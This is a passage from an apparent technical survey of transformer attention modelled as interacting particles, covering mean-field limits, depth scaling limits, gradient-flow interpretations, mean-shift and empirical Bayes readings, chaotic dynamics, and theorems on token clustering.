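Without a mask, swapping the labels of two tokens changes nothing about the motion, so the empirical measure μ contains everything that the dynamics need. The ratio of integrals against μ from the first section is now the velocity at a point x, written v[μ](x), with a projection Pₓ in front for motion on the sphere. The measure then obeys the continuity equation,

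∂μ/∂t + div(μ v[μ]) = 0.

According to this equation, the mass in any region changes only through what flows across its boundary. The equation is hard because μ also determines the velocity field that moves it. For n tokens, though, the equation is another way to write the n original equations, with each token carrying mass 1/n.

The mean-field limit replaces those n lumps of mass with a smooth distribution. It is useful only if a long input that starts close to the smooth distribution also stays close to it. Mathematicians measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance that mass has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Castin, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers*, prove a bound of the form

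W(μ(t), ν(t)) ≤ C(t, R₀) W(μ(0), ν(0))

for any two distributions that start inside a ball of radius R₀. The result covers softmax attention, several of its variants, multiple heads and weights that change with depth. It leaves out the feed-forward part and normalisation. At any fixed depth, the error therefore goes to zero as the starting distributions approach each other.

The proof starts from the fact that a softmax output is an average, which limits how fast the tokens can spread out. At time t they lie within a radius R(t) that grows at most exponentially. Within this radius, a small change in x or μ can cause only a limited change in velocity, so small differences compound over time at a limited rate.

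The guarantee on the approximation weakens quickly with depth. Castin and colleagues point out that C is exponential in R(t), which is itself exponential in t. With R₀ and the norm of V both equal to 1, and ignoring the other constants, C is about 15 at t = 1, about 5 × 10⁸ at t = 3 and more than 10⁶⁴ at t = 5. If every layer counts as one unit of time, the guarantee is useless after a handful of layers. On the unit sphere the radius can't grow, so by the same argument C is only exponential in t, which is much better but still poor for a deep network.

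These are worst-case bounds, and real errors may be far smaller. But one example from Castin and colleagues shows that the danger is real. Let the tokens start with a Gaussian distribution centred at zero, with Q and K the identity and V = 0.1 times the identity. The distribution stays Gaussian, and its variance s in each direction satisfies

ds/dt = 0.2 s².

If s = 1 at the start, s becomes infinite at t = 5. A finite sample of tokens from the same Gaussian has a furthest member, so the radius bound applies and the tokens remain finite at every depth. The smooth limit therefore can't describe a finite sample, however large, beyond t = 5. The blow-up occurs because the exponential kernel gives enormous weight to the rare tokens far from the centre. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the starting distribution to fit inside a ball.

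In *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers*, Liu and Herty (2026) bound the distance between a finite system of N tokens and its limit. They assume that the weights are bounded and that the starting vectors are independent and lie in a bounded region. They allow a feed-forward part as long as its output doesn't change too steeply. In d dimensions with d > 4, the bound shrinks like N^(−1/d). For vectors with 512 entries, as in the original transformer, this factor is 1 for one token and 0.97 for a million. Halving it would take about 10¹⁵⁴ times as many tokens.

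That is probably much too pessimistic, because the Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions, and filling a 512-dimensional space would take far too many samples. Attention at a given query depends on only two averages, one for the numerator and one for the denominator, and the average of a fixed bounded function over independent samples has an error of order 1/√N. Liu and Herty's bound also has a prefactor that grows with depth, so even with many tokens the bound weakens over long times.

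Tokens in a text are not independent, but the result of Castin and colleagues doesn't require independence. It requires only that the starting distributions approach a limit. This is plausible for long texts without position encodings, because the starting vectors then come from a finite vocabulary and μ is a table of word frequencies, which tend to stabilize in a long text on one subject.

But such a model could not distinguish two uses of the same word in one input. If "bank" occurs twice, both copies start at the same point and follow the same velocity field, so they have the same vector at every depth, even if one means the side of a river and the other a financial institution.

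### Adding word order and the causal mask

Adding a position encoding to the starting vectors separates the two banks, and one velocity field still moves all the tokens. Encodings that act inside attention at every layer, such as rotary encodings, are harder to describe this way because each particle needs a permanent position label.

With a causal mask, the tokens no longer share a single velocity field. Token 5 responds to the first five tokens and token 6 to the first six, so two tokens at the same point can move apart. The force also becomes entirely one-sided, so token 1 acts on token 100 but not the other way round. In the normalised sphere model with a mask, the first token attends only to itself and doesn't move.

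The empirical measure alone can't describe this, since it contains no record of the order. Castin and colleagues follow earlier work in giving each particle an extra coordinate s between 0 and 1 for its place in the text. The distribution μ̄ now lives on pairs (s, x), and the velocity at such a pair is

( 0, ∫_{τ≤s} k(x, y) V y dμ̄(τ, y) / ∫_{τ≤s} k(x, y) dμ̄(τ, y) ).

The zero keeps the label fixed, and both integrals run only over particles up to position s. This restores a single continuity equation in a space with one more dimension.

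However, it doesn't restore the stability bound. Suppose two tokens at almost the same position in the text swap vectors. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new inputs is tiny, because moving each token slightly along the position axis undoes the swap. But for a token that attends only up to a point between the two positions, one vector has replaced the other, and the attention average may change a lot. Castin and colleagues therefore use a distance that compares the two inputs position by position and doesn't allow mass to move along the position axis.

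Their theorem for masked attention also requires a fixed share of the mass to sit at position 0. Ordinary text doesn't meet this condition, because the first of n tokens holds a share of 1/n, which vanishes in the limit. They relate the condition to adding a null token at the start that absorbs some of the attention weight, as an attention sink does.

Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, instead keep the position p as a continuous coordinate. They treat the token vectors at each depth as a function of p, and attention integrates from 0 to p. Their model has most of the parts of a real decoder, including the feed-forward part and normalisation. But to show that masked attention over a finite number of tokens approaches this integral, they assume that the vectors vary smoothly with position. The earlier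 objection to the integral reading of text applies here too, because adjacent words have no reason to have similar vectors.

### Letting the number of layers grow

As the number of layers L increases, each update has to shrink, or their sum would grow without limit. How fast they should shrink depends on whether the updates in neighbouring layers point in similar directions. With 100 layers, updates of length 0.01 that all point the same way add up to a total of length 1. If their directions are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the total length is typically 0.1. To get a total length of about 1 from random directions, each update needs a length of 0.1, which is 1/√100.

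As the number of layers L goes to infinity, updates scaled by 1/L give an ordinary differential equation if the weights vary smoothly from layer to layer. If the weights are instead independent and random with mean zero, updates scaled by 1/√L give a stochastic differential equation, whose paths are random and jagged at every scale.

A deep network doesn't automatically satisfy the smoothness condition for the ordinary equation. In *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) bound the distance between a residual network and the corresponding differential equation. The bound is tight, and it doesn't go to zero with depth unless the layers' functions vary smoothly. They also prove that gradient descent preserves smoothness, with an error of order 1/L, but only for linear layers and a small enough initial loss. Huan and Yuan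 prove that the network follows the flow if the layer weights converge to a limiting function of depth, but they don't prove that training produces such weights.

Practitioners usually draw each layer's initial weights independently, so the weights don't vary smoothly with depth. Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, get around this by letting the number of heads H grow as well. The matrices in layers 10 and 11 are still unrelated, but with many heads per layer, the sum over heads depends mainly on the distribution of the matrices. That distribution is initially the same in every layer, and they show that it continues to vary smoothly with depth during training.

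Their theorem is the strongest result so far on trained transformers. It concerns AdamW, the optimiser behind most large language models, which adapts the step for each weight and also shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The shrinkage is essential to the proof, because it keeps the weights inside a bounded region for the whole of training. After any fixed number of training steps, the root-mean-square distance between the token vectors of the network and those of the limiting equation is at most a constant times

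1/L + L^(−1/3) H^(−1/2).

The bound holds uniformly over all inputs in a ball, including inputs absent from training, and the constant doesn't depend on the number of tokens. Halving the second term takes four times as many heads or eight times as many layers.

The network in the theorem is far from a language model. It has no feed-forward part, normalisation or causal mask, and it divides each layer's update by L and by H. The constant also depends on the number of training steps, so the result doesn't cover training that goes on indefinitely. With common initialisations, the limiting equation starts out trivial because the output matrices are independent of the rest and average to zero. The mean velocity is therefore zero, and the tokens don't move until training changes it.

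For random weights and 1/√L scaling, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, derive the stochastic limit on the sphere. They fix Q and K and draw a new value matrix for each layer, with independent bounded entries of mean zero and variance σ². As L grows, the tokens approach the solution of

dxᵢ = σ P_{xᵢ}[dW A(xᵢ)] − ½(d − 1)σ² |A(xᵢ)|² xᵢ dt,

where A(xᵢ) is the attention average before the value matrix acts on it, and W is a matrix of independent Brownian motions, the continuous version of random walks. The first term gives the token a random sideways kick. Since a straight step along a tangent always ends slightly outside a sphere, the second term pulls the token back in. Only the variance of the value matrix matters, so different initialisation schemes lead to the same limit.

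All tokens share the same W, because each layer applies one value matrix to all of them. Two tokens with the same vector therefore receive the same random update and remain identical. In a gas, by contrast, each molecule has its own collisions, and earlier stochastic models of attention gave each token independent noise.

The equation describes a network before training. Fedorov and colleagues expect training to add a deterministic part, with strong correlations between successive layers, and cite supporting experiments on residual networks. A trained model might then lie between the two limits.

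### How smoothly tokens move in trained models

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the motion directly. They ran web text through Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes, and recorded the angle between each token's vector before and after every layer. The first and last layers turn the vector by close to 90°. In the 410-million-parameter model, 99.6% of tokens turn by similar amounts at every layer in between, around 0.45 radians (26°). The other 0.4% hardly move in the middle layers, and those that Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of documents.

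*Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar jump at the end of several open models, where the hidden state moves much farther in the final layer than in the middle layers. A smooth flow describes both ends of the network poorly, even if it fits the layers between them.

In the middle layers, deeper Pythia models take smaller steps, and the average angle is roughly proportional to 1/L. This matches the scaling of the ordinary differential equation, even though the architecture doesn't divide the updates by L. But successive updates don't point in nearly the same direction, as they would if the layers followed the equation.

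| | Size of one layer's update | Directions of successive updates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary differential equation | proportional to 1/L | nearly parallel |
| Stochastic equation | proportional to 1/√L | unrelated |
| Middle layers of Pythia | roughly proportional to 1/L | weakly related |

The sizes and directions fit different limits. Liu and colleagues propose that the middle layers form an ensemble in which each layer produces a small, noisy version of the same overall change, and the errors partly cancel.

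To test this, they trained small residual networks, without attention, to imitate a much deeper one. If the deep network used the same weights in every layer, so that its motion was smooth, the loss due to limited depth eventually fell like 1/L³. If its layers had independent weights, the loss fell like 1/L. For language models, a fit to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla family gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the independent case. But the smooth case also gave an exponent near 1 when training was incomplete, and the exponent stayed near 1 longest when the target predictions were sharply peaked. Liu and colleagues argue that incomplete training is unlikely to explain the language-model result, but don't claim to have ruled out other mechanisms.

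A differential equation might still describe the averaged motion even if the ensemble account is right. In Gibson and Reisinger's limit, individual layers can be noisy and poorly correlated while their average varies smoothly with depth. They cite an earlier result for residual networks in which the noise leaves an error of order 1/√L in the final vector at fixed width. Near a minimum of the loss, an error of that size raises the loss by about 1/L, which matches the Chinchilla fit. The Pythia measurement compares only adjacent layers, so it rules out a smooth path from one layer to the next but doesn't settle whether averages over groups of layers move smoothly.

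Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measures how each Pythia layer stretches small disturbances in the token vectors. Training strengthens this stretching and makes its directions less aligned between consecutive layers. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that training smooths out the differences between neighbouring layers.

Real transformers have between 6 and about 100 layers, each usually with its own weights. Farid concludes that concepts such as attractors, which describe a system's behaviour after unlimited time, need finite-time versions before they can apply to a forward pass. For a model with 24 layers, a theorem about where the tokens end up is useful only if it also gives a good estimate of how far they get in 24 steps.

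## Does attention follow the gradient of an energy?

In the sphere models, attention follows the gradient of an energy. A single function of the token positions rises whenever the tokens move, which is a large part of why mathematicians can prove where the tokens end up. With softmax, attention follows a gradient only under an unusual way of measuring distance. The query-key product must also be symmetric and equal to the value matrix, and ordinary training enforces neither condition. With other weights, tokens can circle forever or move chaotically.

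### From one point to a distribution

A point follows a gradient flow if its velocity is the gradient of some function E, dx/dt = ∇E(x), or minus the gradient if it moves downhill. When it moves uphill, E grows at the rate |dx/dt|² by the chain rule. Since E rises whenever the point moves, the point can't cycle back to a place it has left.

The direction of steepest ascent depends on how we measure distance. If E = x + y, the steepest direction under ordinary distance is the diagonal (1, 1). If a step in the y direction counts as twice as long as an equal step in the x direction, the gradient becomes (1, ¼). Moving that way still raises E, but along a different path.

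Suppose the mass of a distribution μ at each point x moves with velocity v(x). The Wasserstein metric, in the version that averages squared distances, sets the squared speed of the whole distribution to ∫|v(x)|² dμ(x), the average squared speed of its mass. The steepest ascent of E depends on the first variation δE(x), which is the change in E per unit of mass added at x. Moving a little mass from x to a nearby point changes E, per unit of mass moved, by the difference in δE between the two points. The steepest ascent therefore moves all mass up the slope of δE, with velocity v(x) = ∇δE(x).

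### The energy of the unnormalised model

Geshkovski and colleagues use the energy

E(μ) = (1/2β) ∬ exp(β⟨x, y⟩) dμ(x) dμ(y).

Mass added at x enters the double integral twice, once through each variable. The kernel is symmetric, so the two contributions are equal and cancel the factor ½:

δE(x) = (1/β) ∫ exp(β⟨x, y⟩) dμ(y).

Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor βy, and the β cancels. On the sphere only the part of the gradient along the surface counts, which gives

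v(x) = Pₓ ∫ exp(β⟨x, y⟩) y dμ(y).

This is the velocity in the unnormalised sphere model, so that model climbs E.

We can check the sign with two tokens separated by an angle θ. Their energy is (e^β + e^(β cos θ))/4β, which is largest when θ = 0. With β = 2, the energy is 0.94 when the tokens are opposite each other, 1.05 at 90°, 1.26 at 60° and 1.85 when they coincide. In the model, the angle changes at the rate −e^(β cos θ) sin θ, so the tokens approach each other and the energy rises.

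Physicists usually define energy so that a system moves downhill, and −E would fit that convention. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that E is largest when all the mass sits at one point and smallest when it is spread evenly over the sphere. If V is minus the identity, the tokens descend E and spread out. Even when E rises, the tokens may not reach its maximum. If two tokens are exactly opposite each other, the slope of E is zero and they stay where they are.

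### Why softmax breaks this

Let ρ(x) = ∫ exp(β⟨x, y⟩) dμ(y), which is the softmax denominator divided by the number of tokens. The velocity in the normalised model is the gradient of

(1/β) log ρ(x),

so at every moment each token climbs a hill of this height. For the model to be a Wasserstein gradient flow, the height would have to be the response of some energy F.

Adding mass at y must change the response at x by as much as adding the same mass at x changes the response at y, for the same reason that the order of partial derivatives doesn't matter. But mass added at y changes the height at x in proportion to exp(β⟨x, y⟩)/ρ(x), while mass added at x changes the height at y in proportion to exp(β⟨x, y⟩)/ρ(y). These changes differ whenever ρ(x) and ρ(y) differ, and the change is smaller at a token with many close neighbours than at an isolated one.

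The argument has a small gap, because adding a constant to a height doesn't change the motion, and that constant may depend on μ. The three-token example from the earlier sections avoids this gap. Suppose the normalised model moved up the gradient of some energy F. Rotating all the tokens together rotates their velocities too, so the average of F over all rotations would give the same motion. That average doesn't change under rotation, so the tokens' turning rates would have to add up to zero, but in the example they add up to −0.05.

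The problem appears only with three or more tokens. With two, ρ has the same value at both, so the normalised model follows the same path as the unnormalised one, but more slowly.

Sander and colleagues proved the corresponding results in *Sinkformers*, for tokens that move freely in space without normalisation and layers with tied weights. They assume that

W_KᵀW_Q = W_QᵀW_K = −W_V,

where W_Q, W_K and W_V are the query, key and value matrices. The first equality makes the kernel k⁰(x, y) = exp(⟨W_Q x, W_K y⟩) symmetric. The second makes differentiating the kernel produce the value vector. Under this assumption, their Proposition 2 says that attention with the unnormalised kernel descends the energy ½∬ k⁰ dμ dμ. Softmax attention has the velocity −∇ log ∫ k⁰(·, y) dμ(y), and Proposition 3 says that this is not a Wasserstein gradient.

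The assumption has a minus sign that the sphere model, where V and QᵀK are both the identity, does not. The sign reverses every velocity, so tokens move down the energy instead of up, and they repel each other if W_QᵀW_K is positive definite. The failure under softmax doesn't depend on the sign.

### Changing the metric, or changing the attention

Geshkovski and colleagues make the normalised model a gradient flow by measuring distance differently. They multiply the squared speed of token i by its softmax denominator Zᵢ. As in the example of E = x + y, giving the squared speed in one direction a larger weight divides that component of the gradient by the weight. Steepest ascent therefore divides each token's velocity by Zᵢ, as softmax does. In the three-token example the denominators are 13.4, 14.0 and 8.8, so the same gradient would move the isolated third token fastest.

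With this metric, the normalised model climbs the same energy as the unnormalised one, but along a different path. The construction also works for other weights if QᵀK is symmetric and V = QᵀK. The most useful consequences of a gradient flow still hold: the energy never falls, cycles are impossible, and the tokens converge to an equilibrium from any starting arrangement. But the metric's weight on a token's movement now depends on where all the other tokens are. Geshkovski and colleagues note that little has been written about weighted Wasserstein distances of this kind, so fewer existing theorems apply.

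When tokens are not confined to the sphere, their vectors can be arbitrarily long, and for some time the reading of attention as following an energy's gradient was only a formal calculation. One difficulty is that, in some metrics on spaces of distributions, even a smooth energy may have no gradient. *SympFormer* (Stein, Maier and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the calculation is rigorous, including for distributions that extend to infinity. Its analysis still requires a symmetric query-key product and leaves out the causal mask, layer normalisation and multiple heads.

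Sander and colleagues instead change the attention weights and keep the Wasserstein metric. They use Sinkhorn's algorithm, which rescales in turn the weights each token receives and the weights it gives, until both add up to one for every token. Three to five repetitions are usually enough. Attention weights of this kind are called doubly stochastic, and for a symmetric query-key product c(x, y) they have the form

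k^∞(x, y) = exp(c(x, y) + f(x) + f(y)),

for some function f that depends on μ. This is symmetric in x and y, whereas the softmax weight has a correction for x only. Under the same assumption on the matrices, doubly stochastic attention is a Wasserstein gradient flow, with the energy −½∬ k^∞ log(k^∞/k⁰) dμ dμ.

Sander and colleagues show that, for a very narrow kernel and infinitely many tokens, this flow becomes the heat equation once they subtract a term that pushes each token along a fixed linear function of its own vector. The minus sign in the assumption makes the tokens spread out like heat. With the attractive sign, Rigollet describes the corresponding limit of the normalised sphere model as a heat equation run backwards, in which small concentrations of tokens sharpen.

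Doubly stochastic attention doesn't suit language models that predict the next word. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of one. The weights that all tokens place on it must also add up to one, so no other token can attend to it. The same argument then applies to each later token in turn, so every token attends only to itself. Sander and colleagues therefore used doubly stochastic attention only in the encoder of their translation model.

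### The same motion as mean-shift

Statisticians had studied almost the same dynamics decades before transformers, as an algorithm for finding the peaks of a density. The algorithm, mean-shift, goes back to Fukunaga and Hostetler in 1975. It places a Gaussian bump on each data point and adds up the bumps to estimate the density. It then repeatedly moves each point to a weighted average of the data, with more weight on nearby points, which moves the point toward higher estimated density. Points that arrive at the same peak form a cluster.

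The original mean-shift algorithm keeps the estimated density fixed, while Cheng's 1995 blurring version recomputes it from the moved points after every step. Rigollet shows that blurring mean-shift on the sphere is the normalised sphere model. As the first section explained, the attention kernel for unit vectors is a Gaussian up to a constant factor, which disappears when we take the gradient of the logarithm. In continuous time, mean-shift moves each point with velocity ∇ log ρ(x), which is β times its velocity in the normalised model, so the paths are identical.

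The two versions of mean-shift also show where the problem with the energy comes from. When the density is fixed, every point climbs the same density, and the softmax denominator causes no problem. Attention has this form when the queries move but the keys and values don't, for instance when a decoder repeatedly attends to the same encoded sentence. In self-attention, each token's movement changes the density that the other tokens climb, and the denominators make these effects unequal.

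In mean-shift, β sets the width of the kernel. A large β gives narrow bumps and a density with many peaks, so the tokens first gather into many groups, while a small β smooths the density into a few broad peaks.

### Attention as a guess about a noisy vector

*Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* (Smart, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) derives the same motion from a statistical problem. Each noisy vector is a clean vector drawn from an unknown distribution, the prior, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The task is to recover the clean vectors with the smallest mean squared error. If the prior were known, the best estimate would be the posterior mean, the average of all possible clean vectors weighted by how probable each is given the noisy one.

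Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the data. If we use the tokens xⱼ in the context as the prior, the best guess for a noisy vector q is

Σⱼ exp(−|q − xⱼ|²/2σ²) xⱼ / Σₗ exp(−|q − xₗ|²/2σ²),

which is an attention average with β = 1/σ². For example, suppose the context contains the numbers −1 and 1, the noise variance is 0.5, and we observe 0.5. The weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and the guess is 0.76.

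This works in a single layer if the context tokens are clean. If they are noisy too, they are spread out more than the prior, and Smart and colleagues use depth to correct this. Their first stage applies the update

zᵢ ← (1 − η)zᵢ + η × (attention average at zᵢ)

layer after layer, which is blurring mean-shift in small steps. It draws the noisy cloud of tokens together until it approximates the prior. In the second stage, a long skip connection brings back the original noisy vector as a query, and one more attention step computes the posterior mean from the refined cloud.

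The number of layers in the first stage matters. If the prior has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, the tokens start with variance 1.25. In the limit of many tokens and a narrow kernel, this variance falls at a constant rate of 2, in suitable units of time. It reaches the correct value of 1 after a time of 0.125, but would reach zero after 0.625, with all the tokens at one point. The required depth is about βσ²/(2η) layers, or 50 layers for β = 20, noise variance σ² = 0.5 and η = 0.1. In this task, the useful result therefore appears before the energy reaches its maximum, where all the information about the prior would be lost.

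In simulations with 5,000 tokens drawn from a Gaussian, variance fell as predicted only for intermediate values of β. Larger values made the tokens cluster too early, and smaller values made each token average over too much of the cloud. For a prior with two separate peaks, the error approached the lowest achievable error as the context length and number of layers grew. Adding layers helped most when a noisy token could plausibly have come from either peak.

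Smart and colleagues prove that a version of the method recovers the correct posterior mean in the limit, for a class of priors that includes Gaussians. The limits must be taken in order: first infinitely many tokens, then an unbounded region for the starting vectors, and finally an infinitely narrow kernel. The theorem gives no error estimate for a particular context length. Because the method uses hand-set weights and independent tokens, the theorem shows that attention can solve this problem but leaves open whether trained models use attention this way.

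A more general Bayesian reading is possible under a strict condition. According to *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), softmax weights are posterior probabilities if each score equals the log of a prior plus the log of a likelihood, up to a constant shared by all the candidates. A Gaussian likelihood can produce the usual dot product, but completing the square shows that a key k must then have a prior weight proportional to exp(β|k|²/2), so longer keys have a higher prior probability. One can often find some prior and likelihood that fit a given set of scores, so calling attention Bayesian is informative only if there is independent evidence for that prior and likelihood.

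### Cycles and chaos

The simplest way to stop attention from following the gradient of an energy is to let V contain a rotation. If all the tokens coincide at x, each attends to copies of itself, and its velocity is PₓVx for any Q, K and β. If V is a quarter turn of the plane, the tokens move around the circle together forever. In a gradient flow, the energy would rise whenever the tokens moved, but here it must return to its starting value after each lap because the tokens are back where they started. This motion therefore isn't a gradient flow under any metric.

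*From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (Mireles James, 2026) analyses this case for three tokens in the plane. If V has complex eigenvalues a ± iκ, the tokens can circle together with period 2π/κ. This common motion attracts nearby arrangements if a is positive and repels them if a is negative. With a = 0.20 and κ = 2.30, the period is 2.7 units of time, and small differences between the tokens shrink to 58% of their size each period. With a = −0.05, they grow by about 15% each period.

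If only the query-key product is asymmetric, the energy argument no longer applies, but the tokens can still converge to a single point. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that they do so for any Q and K if V is the identity and all the tokens start in one open hemisphere.

Mireles James combined the repelling value matrix, a = −0.05, with an asymmetric query-key matrix and varied only β. At β = 0.1 the tokens' motion appeared to combine two independent rhythms without exactly repeating. At β = 0.55 some starting arrangements settled into a cycle lasting 13.8 time units. At β = 1.25 the motion looked chaotic.

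The evidence for chaos comes from Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which tiny differences between two starting arrangements grow or shrink. Each direction in which the arrangement can change has its own exponent, and a positive exponent means exponential growth. At β = 1.25 the exponents were about 0.11, 0 and −0.31. At the positive rate, a small error grows tenfold in about 21 time units, or nearly eight turns of the common rotation.

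Mireles James then joined several three-token systems, all at β = 1.25, in two ways. In the first, all the tokens share one softmax, which multiplies the weights between groups by a coupling strength ε. In the second, one head computes attention within each group, and another, whose output is multiplied by ε, computes attention between groups.

| System | How the groups interact | ε | Exponents above 0.01 |
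|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | – | – | 1 |
| 6 tokens | Shared softmax | 0.001 | 2 |
| 6 tokens | Shared softmax | 0.1 | 0 |
| 6 tokens | Separate heads | 0.001 | 0 |
| 6 tokens | Separate heads | 0.1 | 2 |
| 60 tokens | Separate heads | 0.1 | 26 |

Twenty separate groups would have 20 exponents above 0.01, so the coupling in the 60-token system seems to have added six directions of growth. Two different starting arrangements gave the same count. But with six tokens, stronger coupling can also remove chaos, depending on the architecture. The same ε doesn't mean the same strength of interaction in both designs, so the rows don't show which design is more prone to chaos.

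Mireles James presents these results as numerical evidence and not as a proof of chaos. They are convincing counterexamples to any general claim that attention settles down, though the exact periodic solution is enough to refute such a claim by itself. They are much weaker evidence about language models. The high dimension comes from the number of tokens, since each vector lies in a plane, and the weights are hand-picked and identical at every depth. The 60-token calculation discards the first 2,000 units of time and measures the next 16,000. If each layer counts as one unit of time, an exponent of 0.11 would multiply a small difference by about 14 over 24 layers. That could matter to the output, but a network can also amplify differences this much without being chaotic.

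### How symmetric are trained weights?

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measured the symmetry of the query-key product in many trained models. Their score compares the sizes of the matrix's symmetric and antisymmetric parts. It is zero at random initialisation, when they are about equally large, and positive when the symmetric part is larger.

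Encoder models such as BERT and ModernBERT, which learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, were consistently more symmetric than decoder models such as GPT, LLaMA 3 and Mistral, which predict the next word. The same difference appeared in models for images and audio. Saponati and colleagues attribute it to the training objective. When a model fills in missing words, each of two words can help predict the other, and the two contributions to the weight update are approximately mirror images. When it predicts the next word, only the earlier word helps predict the later one. Decoders instead develop a few unusually large columns in the query-key matrix. In a 12-layer encoder that Saponati and colleagues trained from scratch, the later layers became more symmetric than the early ones.

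The energy is thus a better approximation for encoders than for the decoder models behind current chatbots. In a decoder, the causal mask would make the interaction between tokens one-sided even if the matrices were symmetric.

It is less clear how much a language model would lose if symmetry were imposed on it. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) argues that using one matrix for both queries and keys prevents a head from expressing direction, because any two tokens then have the same score for each other. A head that looks up earlier information needs the later token to attend to the earlier one, but not the reverse. But Tsai and colleagues found that a symmetric kernel performed about as well in their small experiments, and Sander and colleagues cite a similar result for shared query and key matrices. Saponati and colleagues found that symmetric initialisation improved their encoders on language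 tasks, although training could then break the symmetry.

The other half of the condition, V = QᵀK, is harder to defend, and the symmetry scores don't test it. Under this condition, the rule a head uses to select tokens would also determine what it copies from them, but Elhage and colleagues describe these two functions as separable. For example, a head that finds the previous mention of a name by its spelling could not pass on information about the person's job.

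Multiple heads cause a further problem for softmax. Each head has its own denominator, but changing the metric for a token rescales the contributions of all its heads by the same factor. The change of metric therefore doesn't carry over directly to a layer with several heads, even if every head satisfies the condition on its weights.

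## Why do the idealised particles gather into clusters, and how fast?

In the sphere models, each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, and the only arrangement that survives small disturbances has every token at the same point. With a small β, the tokens get there within a few units of time. With a large β, they first form several groups, which can take a time exponential in β to merge. Mathematicians have proved much of this, but mostly for weights much simpler than a trained network's.

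### The final state is a single point

In three or more dimensions, for any β ≥ 0, all tokens converge to one point from almost every starting arrangement, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero if we draw the starting vectors uniformly from the sphere. This holds for both the normalised and the unnormalised sphere model. Rigollet traces the theorem to 2017 work on synchronisation on spheres, with a refinement in 2024.

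Some starting arrangements never merge into a single cluster. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 2% of the mass at the top of a circle and 49% at each of two points slightly to the left and right of the bottom. The sideways pulls on the top point cancel, so it stays where it is while the two lower points merge, and the two remaining clusters stay at opposite points of the circle forever. A slight sideways shift of the top point would break the balance.

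The proof starts from the energy of the previous section, which never falls. This energy is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, so a 1963 theorem of Łojasiewicz guarantees that the tokens settle at a stationary arrangement. The next step is to show that every stationary arrangement except the single cluster is a saddle, from which some small movement raises the energy. The centre-stable manifold theorem then shows that the starts leading to a saddle have probability zero, so the tokens gather into a single cluster with probability one.

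To find a movement that raises the energy, we can push every token slightly in the same direction w and project it back to the sphere. At a stationary arrangement the first-order change in energy is zero, so we need the second-order change. One part of it is never negative. The other part is a sum over pairs of tokens. If we average it over all directions w, a pair with cosine c contributes a positive multiple of

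(1 − c)(d − 2 − c)/d.

For d = 3 this average is (1 − c)²/3. In three or more dimensions, it is positive unless the two tokens coincide. If the average over w is positive, some w must raise the energy. Chen and colleagues use this kind of averaging to extend the result from finitely many tokens to continuous distributions, showing that for d ≥ 3 the only local maxima of the energy are single points.

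On the circle (d = 2), the expression becomes −c(1 − c)/2, which is negative for any pair less than 90° apart, so the argument fails. Geshkovski and colleagues had proved clustering on the circle only for β at most 1 or at least about n²/π², which left a gap from 1 to 104 for 32 tokens. *Synchronization of mean-field models on the circle* (2025) closed that gap. According to Rigollet, the proof covers both models for every β above −0.16, so tokens still cluster when attention slightly favours distant ones.

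### Tokens as coupled oscillators

In 1975 Kuramoto described a model that is also set on a circle. Each oscillator moves around the circle at its own natural frequency while the others pull on it. If the coupling is weak, the oscillators never synchronise. Above a threshold some of them lock together, and with very strong coupling they all do.

In the unnormalised sphere model on the circle, the token at angle θᵢ turns at the rate

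dθᵢ/dt = (1/n) Σⱼ exp(β cos(θⱼ − θᵢ)) sin(θⱼ − θᵢ).

At β = 0 the exponential is 1, and the equation becomes Kuramoto's model with identical frequencies. If the average of the token vectors has length R and angle ψ, the sum simplifies to R sin(ψ − θᵢ), so every token turns towards ψ. As the tokens gather, R grows, which makes them gather faster. They can stop short of a single point only if R is zero or some tokens sit exactly opposite ψ, and a small disturbance ends either situation.

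A positive β makes the tokens respond mainly to their neighbours. At β = 9, the pull exp(β cos Δ) sin Δ between two tokens at an angle Δ is strongest at 19°, where it is about 1,600 times as strong as at 90°. For large β, the strongest pull comes at an angle of about 1/√β radians. A token then has little tendency to move towards the overall average, so groups can form, and Chen and colleagues point out that R no longer has to grow steadily.

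### How fast, from a general start

The global theorem does not give a rate of convergence. The easiest case with a known rate is when all tokens start in an open hemisphere, meaning that some direction w is less than 90° from each of them. The token furthest from w can't move further away, because all the others are at least as close to w. The tokens therefore stay in the hemisphere, and Geshkovski and colleagues prove that they converge to a single point exponentially fast.

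Random tokens always share a hemisphere if there are no more tokens than entries in each vector. With more tokens, Wendel's 1962 formula gives the probability, which is one half when there are twice as many tokens as entries. For vectors with 512 entries, a shared hemisphere is certain with 512 random tokens, has probability one half with 1,024, and is practically impossible with 2,048.

However, the guaranteed rate is very low. For the normalised model, it is 1/(2n e²ᵝ), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for n = 32 tokens and β = 9.

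The proof of the global theorem does not extend to infinitely many tokens. Putting a share ε of the mass at one pole and the rest at the other gives a stationary arrangement for every ε, and its energy varies continuously with ε. Łojasiewicz's inequality therefore fails, since it would make such energies isolated values. There is also no counterpart of the centre-stable manifold theorem to show that the saddles are negligible.

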